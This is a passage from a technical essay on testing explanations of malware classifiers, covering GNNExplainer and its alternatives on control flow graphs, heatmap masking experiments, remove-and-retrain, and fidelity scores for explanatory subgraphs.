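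Gradient descent then adjusts the mask over 100 to 300 steps. Each step runs the masked graph through the frozen network, computes how the loss would change with each $M_{ij}$, and shifts every $M_{ij}$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A threshold then removes the edges with low weights, leaving roughly the desired number. Each file gets a new mask, trained from scratch.

A second mask covers the node features. It has one entry per feature, shared by all nodes, so it can show that the number of call instructions mattered but not in which block. GNNExplainer hides a feature by replacing its values with ones sampled from other nodes rather than with zero, because zero can be informative (a block without any calls, for example).

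### A graph with five blocks

Suppose a piece of ransomware has five blocks. Block A finds the next file, B tests whether it is a document, C encrypts it, D checks whether any files are left, and E exits. The edges are A→B, B→C (for documents), B→D (for everything else), C→D, D→A and D→E.

The classifier in this example has one round of message passing and no ReLU. Each block sends a single number $m_i$ along its outgoing edges, and the score for "malicious" is

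$$z = -1 + \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij}\, m_i$$

where the −1 is what the blocks contribute without any messages. The numbers are −1 for A, 0.5 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D. With all edges at full weight, the score is 2 and the probability of "malicious" is 0.88.

Let every weight start at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 and a probability $p$ of 0.62. Without the entropy penalty, the slope of the loss for each edge is $-(1-p)\,m_i + \alpha$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.005$, the value in the original experiments:

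| Edge | Number sent | Slope at the start | Weight after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C→D | 3 | −1.13 | close to 1 |
| B→C | 0.5 | −0.18 | close to 1 |
| B→D | 0.5 | −0.18 | close to 1 |
| D→A | 0 | +0.005 | drifts towards 0 |
| D→E | 0 | +0.005 | drifts towards 0 |
| A→B | −1 | +0.38 | close to 0 |

The explanatory subgraph consists of C→D, B→C and B→D. With only these edges kept, at full weight, the probability of "malicious" is 0.95, higher than on the whole graph, because A→B counted against the verdict and has been dropped. The loss measures how certain the classifier is of the verdict, not how closely its output matches the original, so minimizing it removes evidence against the verdict as well as irrelevant parts of the graph.

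### How the settings change the subgraph

The starting values of $M$ are random. In the example, B→C and B→D carry the same number and have the same slope, so under plain gradient descent the one that starts higher stays higher. If the analyst asks for two edges, the result is C→D plus whichever of the other two started higher. B→C and B→D have opposite roles in the program, because B→C sends documents to be encrypted and B→D lets other files pass.

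The mask's starting values matter more if the optimisation stops early. Ying and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 300 steps with Adam, an optimiser that moves each number by roughly the learning rate per step. Taken literally, these settings let a weight rise from 0.5 to only about 0.57. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) raised the rate to 0.5 in one experiment to make sure the mask converged.

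The user chooses the size budget, and the explainer fills it whether or not the added edges matter. With a budget of four edges, the example would also include D→A or D→E, which contribute nothing. Ying and colleagues set the budget to 10 for their molecules and Reddit threads, but describe it as a number of nodes in one sentence and a number of edges in the next. For programs, the difference between counting nodes and counting edges is large. In *CFGExplainer*, Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues worked with control flow graphs of up to 7,352 blocks and 13,576 edges. In a graph of that size, the top 10% of edges could touch up to 37% of the blocks.

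The size penalty affects which edges survive. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.1 in the example, only C→D remains. At 0.05, the weights of B→C and B→D sum to about 0.39, and any split between them gives the same loss. An entropy penalty would break the tie, but for a reason unrelated to the program. He et al. show that this penalty has no effect on average at a weight of 0.5, and that once the weight moves away from 0.5, the penalty pushes each edge further in the direction of its first step.

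A penalty that suits molecules may be far too strong for programs. Suppose a program's 10,000 edges together contribute 10 to its score. The average edge then contributes 0.001, well below an $\alpha$ of 0.005. The slope is positive for nearly every edge, so the penalty pushes almost the whole mask towards zero. The remaining ranking may depend more on the mask's random starting values than on the network.

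The user also chooses which label to explain. In the example, an explanation of "benign" keeps only A→B. When the verdict is correct, the predicted and true labels are the same. For a false alarm, the user can explain the predicted label to look for what triggered the alarm, or the true label to look for what should have prevented it. Reports don't always make clear which label they explain. *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* describes a comparison with the true class in its text but defines $y$ as the predicted label.

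### When the mask is only the sign of a gradient

In the five-block example, the slopes at the start already gave the answer. He and colleagues prove that this holds for a network with one linear layer, where the mutual information is highest for the subgraph containing exactly the edges that raise the score. For deeper networks, they prove that an edge's best weight is 1 if raising its weight raises the score at every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if raising it always lowers the score. In these cases, GNNExplainer amounts to computing the gradient once and keeping the edges where it is positive, a baseline they call Positive Gradients.

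The mask therefore doesn't show how large an edge's effect is. The edge C→D carries six times as much as B→C, yet both weights end up close to 1.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. He and colleagues trained a one-layer network to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. The GNNExplainer masks and Positive Gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale. When they reversed the target class, GNNExplainer returned the evidence against the verdict instead, so a second run with the other label is an easy way to recover the evidence the first run leaves out. With a four-layer network that predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.85.

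The theory has less support for a malware classifier, which assigns one label to a whole graph. He and colleagues lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in small steps and checked whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients did when the networks classified single nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs, so the proof's condition did not hold for whole graphs. The masks still resembled Positive Gradients to some extent, perhaps because the penalties remove edges whose effect is uncertain. None of the graphs were programs, and the proofs consider one edge at a time.

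Positive Gradients requires only one backward pass, so it is worth running alongside GNNExplainer. If both return the same edges, GNNExplainer's optimisation added little. If they differ, either the effect of an edge depends on the mask weights or the descent hasn't converged, and repeating the descent with more steps helps to tell which.

### What is different about programs

Size is the most obvious difference. Herath and colleagues needed 42.8 minutes on average for one GNNExplainer explanation. They describe the mask as a matrix with a row and a column for every block. A graph of 7,352 blocks therefore needs 54 million entries, of which at most 13,576 correspond to edges. The graphs in *Explainable Malware Detection* are much larger. Extracting them without running the programs produced 266 million blocks from 2,833 files, or about 94,000 per file.

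Control flow also has a direction, which many graph networks discard. Some common types need a symmetric adjacency matrix, so the preparation step adds a reverse edge for every edge. This makes different program structures look the same. For example, the edges B→C, C→D and B→D let the program skip block C, while B→C, C→D and D→B form a loop, but both become the same triangle once the reverse edges are added.

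In *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Sun, Li and Dong (2025) prove that the best subgraph of a directed graph carries at least as much information about the label as the best subgraph of the same size without directions. This is expected, because the undirected graph can always be derived from the directed one. They also tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which direction mattered and the correct explanation was known. They scored it by how well it ranked the correct edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the directions raised the score from 0.793 to 0.914. On a standard benchmark where direction was irrelevant, the scores were 0.925 and 0.926.

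Each way of preparing the graphs required a newly trained network, so part of the improvement may come from better classifiers rather than better explanations of the same one. Sun and colleagues didn't test malware, where the loss could be larger because the order of steps is part of what a program does, or smaller if a classifier relies mainly on the contents of the blocks. If the classifier received an undirected graph, the arrows in a drawing of its explanation come from the disassembler, and the network can't have used them.

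The highlighted edges also tend to be scattered. A program classifier pools all blocks, so edges in distant functions can both matter, whereas a network that classifies a single node can only use messages that reach that node, which keeps the explanation connected. Ying and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece. This suits a chemical group but could discard relevant code in a program, where one piece might collect passwords and another send them away. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) proposes Greedy Edge-wise Composition, which builds the subgraph edge by edge, favouring high weights while aiming to keep it well connected. With a fixed number of edges, though, any edge added for connection takes the place of one with a higher weight.

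The control flow graph is sometimes disconnected before the explainer runs. The 266 million blocks in *Explainable Malware Detection* formed 135 million separate components, an average of about two blocks each. No method of selecting edges can join these components into a connected account of what the program does.

The node features are perhaps the most serious limit. Herath and colleagues describe each block by 12 numbers, such as its counts of calls, arithmetic instructions, comparisons and text strings. A call that deletes a file and a call that reads the clock each add one to the same count. A block that encrypts data can have the same numbers as one that computes a checksum. A high edge score then means that a block with certain counts, in a certain position in the graph, supported the verdict. An analyst who finds encryption in that block has learned something about the program, but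 the network's input did not include that fact.

Richer features help only partly. Shokouhinejad and colleagues encode each instruction as 438 numbers, including its operation code, so their classifier can distinguish an XOR from an addition. They then merge the instructions of a block into one vector and compress it to 64 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. If they merge the instructions by taking an average or a maximum, the order of the instructions is lost. The 64 numbers also have no labelled meaning, so a reader could not interpret a feature mask over them.

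A verdict can depend on a block without depending on any edge. Pooling includes every block's own vector, like the −1 in the five-block example, whether or not messages reach the block, so an edge mask can't reduce that contribution. If a network flags a program only because one block contains 300 arithmetic instructions, GNNExplainer will still return a set of edges, even though the verdict doesn't depend on them.

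### Three alternatives to GNNExplainer

PGExplainer learns one rule for scoring edges and applies it to every graph. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, take the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the trained classifier computes for the two ends of an edge and feed them into a small network, which returns a score $\omega_{ij}$ (here any number, not a weight between 0 and 1). During training, they draw a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and set its weight to

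$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

A low temperature $\tau$ brings the weights close to 0 or 1. The small network learns to minimise the cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs on the original and sampled graphs. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists a further penalty that keeps the subgraph sparse. A new file needs no optimisation of its own. In tests by Herath and colleagues, this cut the time per explanation to 6.4 minutes, after almost three hours of training. But the network learns what mattered in the training programs, so an unusual file may get a highlight that fits similar programs better.

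SubgraphX looks for whole subgraphs instead of scoring edges. As Herath and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the full graph and removes nodes step by step, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branches to explore further. It rates each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a game-theory method of dividing a gain fairly among players. Here the gain is the network's prediction, and the value is the average amount a candidate adds to it when combined with various other parts of the graph. This can credit blocks that matter only together, which separate edge scores can miss. But the search has to be repeated for every file, and one explanation took 127.8 minutes.

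Herath and colleagues designed CFGExplainer specifically for malware, and it ranks blocks instead of edges. A scoring network takes each block's vector from the trained classifier and returns a number between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the vector by this number and passes the result to a second, newly trained classifier, which learns to reproduce the original verdicts. Training the scoring network and second classifier together raises the scores of blocks that help reproduce those verdicts. To explain a file, the method removes the lowest-scoring blocks, for example a tenth of the total, recomputes the vectors and scores for the rest, and repeats. The analyst gets a ranking of all blocks and a series of shrinking subgraphs in about four minutes. However, the scores reflect which blocks help the second classifier reproduce the first one's verdicts, and two classifiers can reach the same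 verdict from different blocks. Tests on the original classifier are needed to show whether these explanations are better or worse than GNNExplainer's.

### Smaller graphs and single instructions

Another way to get readable explanations is to shrink the graph before training the classifier. *Explainable Malware Detection* compares several methods. Leaf Prune removes every node with at most one edge, in a single pass. Comp Prune removes a chosen share of the smallest components. K-core repeatedly deletes nodes with fewer than $k$ neighbours, and Walk Index Sparsification removes edges between poorly connected nodes. Averaged over the study's two kinds of graph, accuracy was 94.5% without pruning and 95.4% with Leaf Prune, so the nodes Leaf Prune removed were of little use to the classifier. K-core lowered accuracy to 88.9%.

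The blocks that Leaf Prune removes may still be useful to the analyst. In the five-block example, it removes only the exit. But a block that wipes the disk and then ends the program also has just one edge, so Leaf Prune would remove it too, and no explanation of the resulting classifier could highlight it. Such an explanation is faithful, because the classifier never received the block, but anyone who reads the subgraph as a summary of the malicious behaviour would miss the disk wipe.

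The same study also used function call graphs, in which each node is a whole function and each edge means that one function calls another. A language model converted each function's name into a vector, which served as the node's features. An explanation can then list function names, which are easier to read than anonymous blocks. However, compiled malware often retains few names apart from those of imported functions, and the malware's author can change names.

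In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) gave every instruction its own node. They point out that a block-level graph merges each block's instructions into one vector, so no explainer can trace importance back to a single instruction. Their assembly flow graph replaces each block with a chain of its instructions. The block's incoming edges lead to the first instruction, and its outgoing edges leave from the last.

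The resulting graphs are so large that Higgins and colleagues first merge neighbouring blocks into larger nodes and train a classifier on the merged graphs. They explain its verdicts with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank baseline to its actual values. They chose this method over GNNExplainer because earlier work had found GNNExplainer's explanations less consistent. They then expand only the highlighted part into instructions, train a second classifier on these smaller graphs and explain its verdicts.

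The final highlight therefore explains the second classifier's verdict, even if the first classifier flagged the program, and it covers only the part of the program that the first explanation selected. The second classifier receives only operation codes, so the highlight can mark a call instruction even though the input doesn't identify the function being called. The highlight gives an analyst an exact place to start reading, but removing the marked instructions rarely changed even the second classifier's verdict (about 5% of correctly classified files when the researchers skipped the merging step).

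## Testing a heatmap by masking the highlighted bytes

Masking overwrites parts of a file and runs the network again. If the network used the bright region of the heatmap, overwriting that region should lower the score for the class in the verdict. The test takes little compute, but its results are easy to misread because overwriting bytes can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the heatmap.

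### Why the formula isn't enough

It would be convenient to skip the test by choosing an explanation method with good mathematical properties. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that two popular properties don't make this safe. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs:

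$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $x$ is the input and $X'$ is a random baseline input. The second property, linearity, means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem applies to any moderately flexible class of models, including neural networks. For these models, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, such as whether the score rises or falls when a feature changes slightly.

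A model with a single pixel as its input shows why. Suppose its score is 1.0 at the pixel's current brightness and averages 0.4 over the baseline. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is the difference, 0.6. Two such models can have this same attribution even if brightening the pixel raises one model's score and lowers the other's, because differences at other brightness levels can keep both averages at 0.4. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each feature can have its own function of this kind.

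Does this cover Grad-CAM? No, because Grad-CAM isn't complete. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it as linear but not complete, and *GRALIS* (2026) lists it as not complete and only partly linear. The disagreement about linearity probably comes from the ReLU. If one score gives a cell +3 and another gives it −2, the separate heatmaps show 3 and 0, but the heatmap for the sum of the scores shows 1. (The introduction by Sarpong and Commey describes the theorem as a limit on every attribution method, which is more than it proves.)

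Before the ReLU, the cells of a ResNet's Grad-CAM map add up to the score minus a constant, but the sum doesn't show what each byte contributed.

Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that a method works. In tests on image data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that all the methods they tried, including plain gradients and LIME, performed close to random guessing. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes a separate problem with CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises and that gives the same maps on a ResNet. Adding the same constant to every cell for every class changes the heatmap but leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the verdict, unchanged. For example, three cells with the values 4, 1 and −2 appear as 1, 0.25 and 0 after the usual scaling by the maximum. If 100 is added to each, they appear as 1, 0.97 and 0.94, so a map with one clear hot spot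 becomes almost uniformly red.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues offer is to query the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Masking is a simple way to do that.

### The basic procedure

1. Divide the file into regions, such as heatmap cells or file sections, and rank them by heat.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked region, then the top two, and so on. Run the network each time and record the score.
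3. Do the same with randomly chosen regions of equal size, and repeat this with many random choices.
4. Do the same from the bottom of the ranking.

Plotting the classifier's score against the amount masked gives three curves, one each for masking the top-ranked bytes, the bottom-ranked bytes, and randomly chosen bytes. If the heatmap is faithful, the top-ranked curve falls fastest and the bottom-ranked curve slowest. The random curve is a necessary baseline because almost any network will fail if enough of its input is masked. The bottom-ranked curve tests whether the dark regions are unimportant, and a heatmap can fail this test even if its top-ranked curve falls faster than the random one.

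These tests check whether the verdict needs the highlighted region (necessity). To check whether the region is enough to produce the verdict (sufficiency), one starts from a blank file and restores regions, hottest first, to see how soon the verdict returns.

Redundancy can hide a region's importance. As Sarpong and Commey point out, masking a region measures only its effect when everything else is in place. If a malware family has the same marker in both .rdata and .data, masking either section alone changes nothing, but masking both may flip the verdict. The ranking of regions is also unreliable in such cases. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two features are collinear (they rise and fall together), deciding which one ranks higher amounts to a coin flip. Masking regions both singly and in groups is therefore worthwhile.

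### Masking whole file sections

de Jonge applied this procedure to malware images in a bachelor's thesis at Delft. The dataset contained 10,010 neutered files, which keep their signatures but no longer work as malware. They were split evenly into 14 classes, 12 of malware and two of benign programs. A ResNet-18 trained on 70% of the files reached an accuracy of 99.93% on about 1,500 test files, which corresponds to a single error.

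De Jonge computed section scores with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP and averaged them by family. For Windows programs, the top three sections were the same under all three methods. Their SHAP averages were 0.420 for .rdata, 0.410 for .data and 0.389 for .eh_frame, followed by .text at 0.317. For Linux programs, the ten highest Grad-CAM averages all lay between 0.521 and 0.572, so the choice of a top three is close to arbitrary.

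The masking experiment measured accuracy again after each family's top-ranked sections were painted black. Masking the section Grad-CAM ranked first reduced accuracy to 76.96%, and masking its top two reduced it to 38.55%. SHAP was better at identifying the single most important section, as masking it reduced accuracy to 62.92%, but the two methods performed about equally from three sections on. LIME performed worst throughout. For every number of sections from one to five, masking the sections ranked highest by any of the three methods lowered accuracy more than masking random ones. Using random noise instead of black gave similar results.

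This is good evidence that the network depended on something in those sections. Masking the second section lowered accuracy more than masking the first (38 points against 23). This could mean that the two sections contain some of the same information, or that the masked image had become too unlike the network's training images.

The results for the lowest-ranked sections are less reassuring. Masking the two lowest left accuracy above 99.8% for all three methods, but masking Grad-CAM's three lowest reduced it to 64.3%, roughly 8% below the result for randomly chosen sections. Accuracy dropped similarly when LIME's four lowest were masked, but was still 85.7% with SHAP's five lowest masked. De Jonge concludes that the methods are better at finding important sections than unimportant ones.

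In the section averages for Windows programs, Grad-CAM and LIME both rank .text near the bottom, whereas SHAP ranks it fourth from the top. The accuracy may therefore have collapsed when .text entered the mask. If so, either the network used the code and Grad-CAM and LIME ranked it too low, or the black area was large enough to cause the errors by itself, since .text is often one of the largest sections in a program. Grad-CAM and LIME also rank .bss near the bottom, but it normally takes up no space in the file, so masking it proves little.

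The comparison with random choice also has a size problem, because De Jonge drew random sections without matching their size to the highlighted ones. The thesis reports that heat barely correlated with section size (0.097 for Grad-CAM), so the method wasn't simply picking large sections. But a weak correlation across all sections doesn't guarantee that the highlighted and random masks covered similar numbers of bytes. The random masks also often included important sections. In a file with ten sections, three random picks have a 71% chance of including at least one of the top three.

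A more basic problem for justifying a single verdict is that De Jonge ranked the sections by family average, so the experiment didn't test any individual file's heatmap. Suppose the heatmap of one Adware file is brightest over .reloc, while .rdata has the highest average for the family. The experiment would mask .rdata in that file, and the accuracy would drop whether or not the file's own heatmap was right. The choice of mask also depended on the file's true family, which an analyst with an unknown file wouldn't know.

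De Jonge is also more confident because the three methods agree, with average correlations above 0.90 between their section rankings. But averaging over a family removes much of the disagreement that would matter for one file. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness.

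### When a single black row ruins the verdict

Another Delft bachelor's thesis shows how badly masking can mislead. Cardeira (2026), in *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, used the same kind of network and 14 classes, but also packed the files in several ways and compared different kinds of image. One was the entropy image, in which each pixel shows how random a short stretch of the file is. A window of 256 bytes moves through the file in steps of 16, and at each position the pixel's brightness is proportional to

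$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the window with the value $i$. $H$ is 0 when all the bytes are the same and approaches 8 when they look random. Compressed data looks random, so the entropy image of a ZIP-compressed file is bright almost everywhere.

Cardeira then blacked out rows from the top or the bottom of the images. Brosolo and colleagues had masked the unimportant regions to improve a classifier, whereas Cardeira wanted to find out whether the networks depended on headers and padding. The table gives the accuracy on entropy images for ZIP and for two packers, UPX and MPRESS:

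| Rows blacked out (of 224) | ZIP, from the top | ZIP, from the bottom | UPX, from the top | MPRESS, from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

With ZIP, one black row at the top of the image cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.52, and four rows cut it to 0.07, which is chance for 14 classes. These drops don't establish that the network recognised malware families by the start of the file, presumably its header. A ZIP header has at most 30 bytes and affects two pixels, which is far too little to tell 14 classes apart. That interpretation would also mean that the network depended completely on the top of the image and almost completely on the bottom.

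For UPX and MPRESS, accuracy was higher after blacking out 32 rows than after blacking out 16. Removing more of the file can't give the network more information about it, so at least part of the drop in accuracy must come from how the masked image looks.

Cardeira's explanation is that the masked images were out-of-distribution inputs. The training images of ZIP-compressed files were bright except for a thin strip of padding at the bottom. The network had not been trained on images with a dark band at the top, so its training did not determine how it would respond to one. Entropy images of unpacked programs already contain dark areas, and accuracy on them stayed at 1.00 even with 32 rows masked.

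To check this, Cardeira cropped the bottom ten rows from all the images, enlarged the rest to the original size and trained new networks from scratch. Their accuracy on ZIP files was 0.998. Masking the bottom eight rows of the original images had reduced accuracy to 0.43, and masking 16 had reduced it to 0.19. Cardeira therefore rejected masking as a way to explain the network's decisions.

I would state the conclusion slightly more carefully. The new networks show that the bottom rows are dispensable, but the original network may still have used them.

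The distinction matters because the new networks may have learned to use other clues to the family, such as file size, which was a strong one in this dataset. Cardeira also never cropped the top rows and retrained, although masking did the most damage there. Still, unfamiliar input is by far the best explanation, since it explains why accuracy collapsed when rows were masked from either end and why it recovered when more rows were black.

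### What retraining answers

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network with the same design, trained from scratch on the altered photographs, reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information that the first network seemed to have lost.

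Hooker and colleagues tested heatmaps with a method called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. They trained five networks for each setting because results vary between training runs. Removing the pixels that a good heatmap highlights should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels.

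They also tried an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they removed the first informative feature. The uninformative features shared a noise term with the informative ones, and a model can learn to use them to cancel that noise. Overwriting them disrupts the cancellation, but a retrained model can learn to predict the label without them.

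In the tests on photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random removal. Those tests left out Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs and found Grad-CAM among the best methods. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's smooth maps helped. When they smoothed the maps of their own method, its result became similar to Grad-CAM's.

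Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, examined this suspicion. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, because the blur uses nothing but the heatmap. Yet blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A better ROAR score is therefore no proof that a heatmap is more faithful. (For a squared version of Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth already, the effect of blurring was inconclusive.)

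The shape of the mask strongly affects accuracy. Song and colleagues removed random parts of bird photographs and retrained, once with scattered pixels and once with a single rectangle of the same area. With half the image removed, accuracy was 0.71 for scattered pixels and 0.28 for the rectangle. Grad-CAM's highlights are compact blobs, so a comparison with scattered random pixels would make it look good even if it had placed the blobs at random.

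Another limit of retraining, whichever mask is used, is that it tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if the accuracy still drops after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model as well. That is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, but it's weaker support for a particular verdict. If the accuracy holds, the original network may not have used the region, or it may have relied on it while the new network learned a substitute. Suppose a deployed classifier recognises a family by a string in .rdata, and the same family also has an unusual import table. A network retrained without .rdata can switch to the import table and lose no accuracy, although the deployed classifier would miss the family if the string changed.

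The mask can also reveal a file's family during retraining. If researchers blacked out .rdata in every Mirai file and .data in every Gafgyt file, a new network could learn to tell the families apart by the position of the black band. De Jonge's masks would have this problem if someone retrained on them, because they depend on the family. Masks from individual heatmaps can have it too, to a lesser degree, because files of one family tend to have similar heatmaps. Removing the same section from every file avoids the problem.

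### A protocol for a single verdict

An analyst who wants to test the heatmap of one file can combine these lessons as follows.

The analyst should overwrite bytes in the file and then rebuild the image. Painting over the reduced image is less exact, because its pixels blend bytes from inside and outside the region. The file must keep its length, since deleting bytes would shift everything after them and could change the width of the image. For the same reason, the mask should overwrite only the section's contents and leave the section table unchanged. The analyst should record the predicted class's raw score and its lead over the next-highest class, because the verdict changes only once the damage is large.

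**The test should use several fill values.** Zeros look like padding and random bytes look like packed data, so each can be evidence for some class. Copying in bytes from the same section of other programs keeps the file more realistic. These donor programs should come from several classes, because bytes from a Mirai file may raise the score for Mirai. If the score drops with zeros but not with the other fills, the network probably reacted to the zeros. De Jonge's check with random noise was a step in this direction, but a large block of noise can be as unfamiliar to the network as a large block of black.

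**Match the random controls.** Each control should have the same size and shape as the highlighted region and should not overlap it. Ideally it also has similar entropy, since overwriting code with zeros changes an image far more than overwriting padding with zeros. With $N$ controls, the chance of so large a drop from an arbitrary region is about

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with at least as large a drop}}{1 + N}$$

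If masking the highlighted region lowers the score by 6.1, and none of 99 controls lowers it by more than 3.0, then $p$ is 0.01. With only five controls, $p$ can't be lower than 0.17.

A 7 × 7 map allows an even simpler test, because masking every cell in turn takes only 49 runs. The hottest cell would cause the largest drop by luck only 1 time in 49. The 49 drops are themselves an explanation, and a more direct one than the heatmap, although they still depend on the fill.

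If masking random regions also flips the verdict, as the black rows did on ZIP-compressed files, a large drop from masking the highlighted region doesn't show that those bytes matter more than others. Smaller masks or a different fill may help. If they don't, masking can't test this heatmap.

The report should give results file by file, because an average over a test set can hide a group of files for which the heatmaps are wrong. It should state the share of files in which the highlighted region beat at least 95% of its controls, and compare this with the roughly 5% that would pass by chance. It should also name the class to which each altered file moved. If nearly all of them become "BenignPE", the fill may resemble benign padding.

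Someone with access to the training data can remove the same section from every file, train several new networks and compare them with networks trained without a random section of similar size. If the score drops in the original network and accuracy also drops after retraining, the section very probably holds information that the network used and could not easily replace. If only the original network's score drops, the cause could be that the network relied on a replaceable clue or that the masked file was unlike its training data. Retraining can't distinguish between the two, so the results with different fills become the main evidence.

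A team that trains its own classifier can do better by masking random regions in some of the training files. Because the deployed network was trained on some masked files, the team can test it directly instead of testing a retrained substitute. This works only for the kinds of masks and fills used in training, and the team would have to check that the masking doesn't reduce accuracy on normal files. An outside analyst who can only query a finished classifier has to rely on the fills and the matched controls.

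## Testing a subgraph by keeping it or removing it

An explanatory subgraph can be tested in two ways, much as a heatmap can be tested by masking. One can give the classifier only the subgraph, or the graph with the subgraph removed, and check whether the verdict changes. Most papers on graph explainers report one or both results as fidelity scores.

### The two fidelity scores

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class in its verdict on the whole graph $G$. Let $G_S$ be the explanatory subgraph and $G \setminus G_S$ everything else. Over $N$ files, the scores are

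$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus G_{S,i})\right), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i) - f(G_{S,i})\right)$$

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual interpretation, in which a higher Fidelity+ means a more necessary subgraph and a lower Fidelity− means a more sufficient one. Some researchers count changed verdicts instead of changes in probability, as Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) do for malware in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*. Papers also use the two names differently. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), the formula for Fidelity+ keeps the important subgraph and the one for Fidelity− removes it, so it's worth checking the formulas before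 comparing numbers across papers.

Suppose a piece of ransomware contains two nearly identical encryption routines, one for local disks and one for network drives. The explainer marks the first. The classifier gives "malicious" a probability of 0.95 on the whole graph, 0.90 on the marked routine alone and 0.93 on the rest. Fidelity− is 0.05, so the routine is almost sufficient. Fidelity+ is only 0.02 because the rest of the program contains the other copy, so the routine isn't necessary.

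From these numbers, an analyst can conclude that the marked routine on its own is enough for this classifier to return "malicious". That doesn't establish that the file was flagged because of this routine, or that a version without it would be classified as benign. When the network had the whole program, it may not have used the marked copy at all, since the other copy could have produced the verdict.

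Two more runs would help. The first removes both routines together. If the probability drops to 0.10, while removing either one alone changes it little, the routines provide duplicate evidence. The second keeps only random subgraphs of the same size as the marked routine. If they also score around 0.90, the network classifies nearly any fragment as malicious, and the marked routine's high score is little evidence that that routine matters to the verdict.

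The probability scale can also make Fidelity+ small. If removing a subgraph lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, Fidelity+ is only about 0.01, but the log-odds fall from 9.2 to 4.6, which halves the network's margin. For single files, the raw score is therefore a safer measure than the probability.

Many papers merge the two scores into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. For the ransomware it is

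$$\frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 + 0.95} \approx 0.04$$

which is close to the worst possible value, although the explanation correctly identified one of two copies. If one counts changed verdicts instead, the score is exactly 0. Something similar may lie behind a result from Higgins and colleagues. Their characterization score fell from 0.675 on graphs of merged blocks to 0.030 on graphs of single instructions, mainly because of Fidelity+. The merged number alone wouldn't reveal whether the instruction-level highlights were insufficient or merely dispensable.

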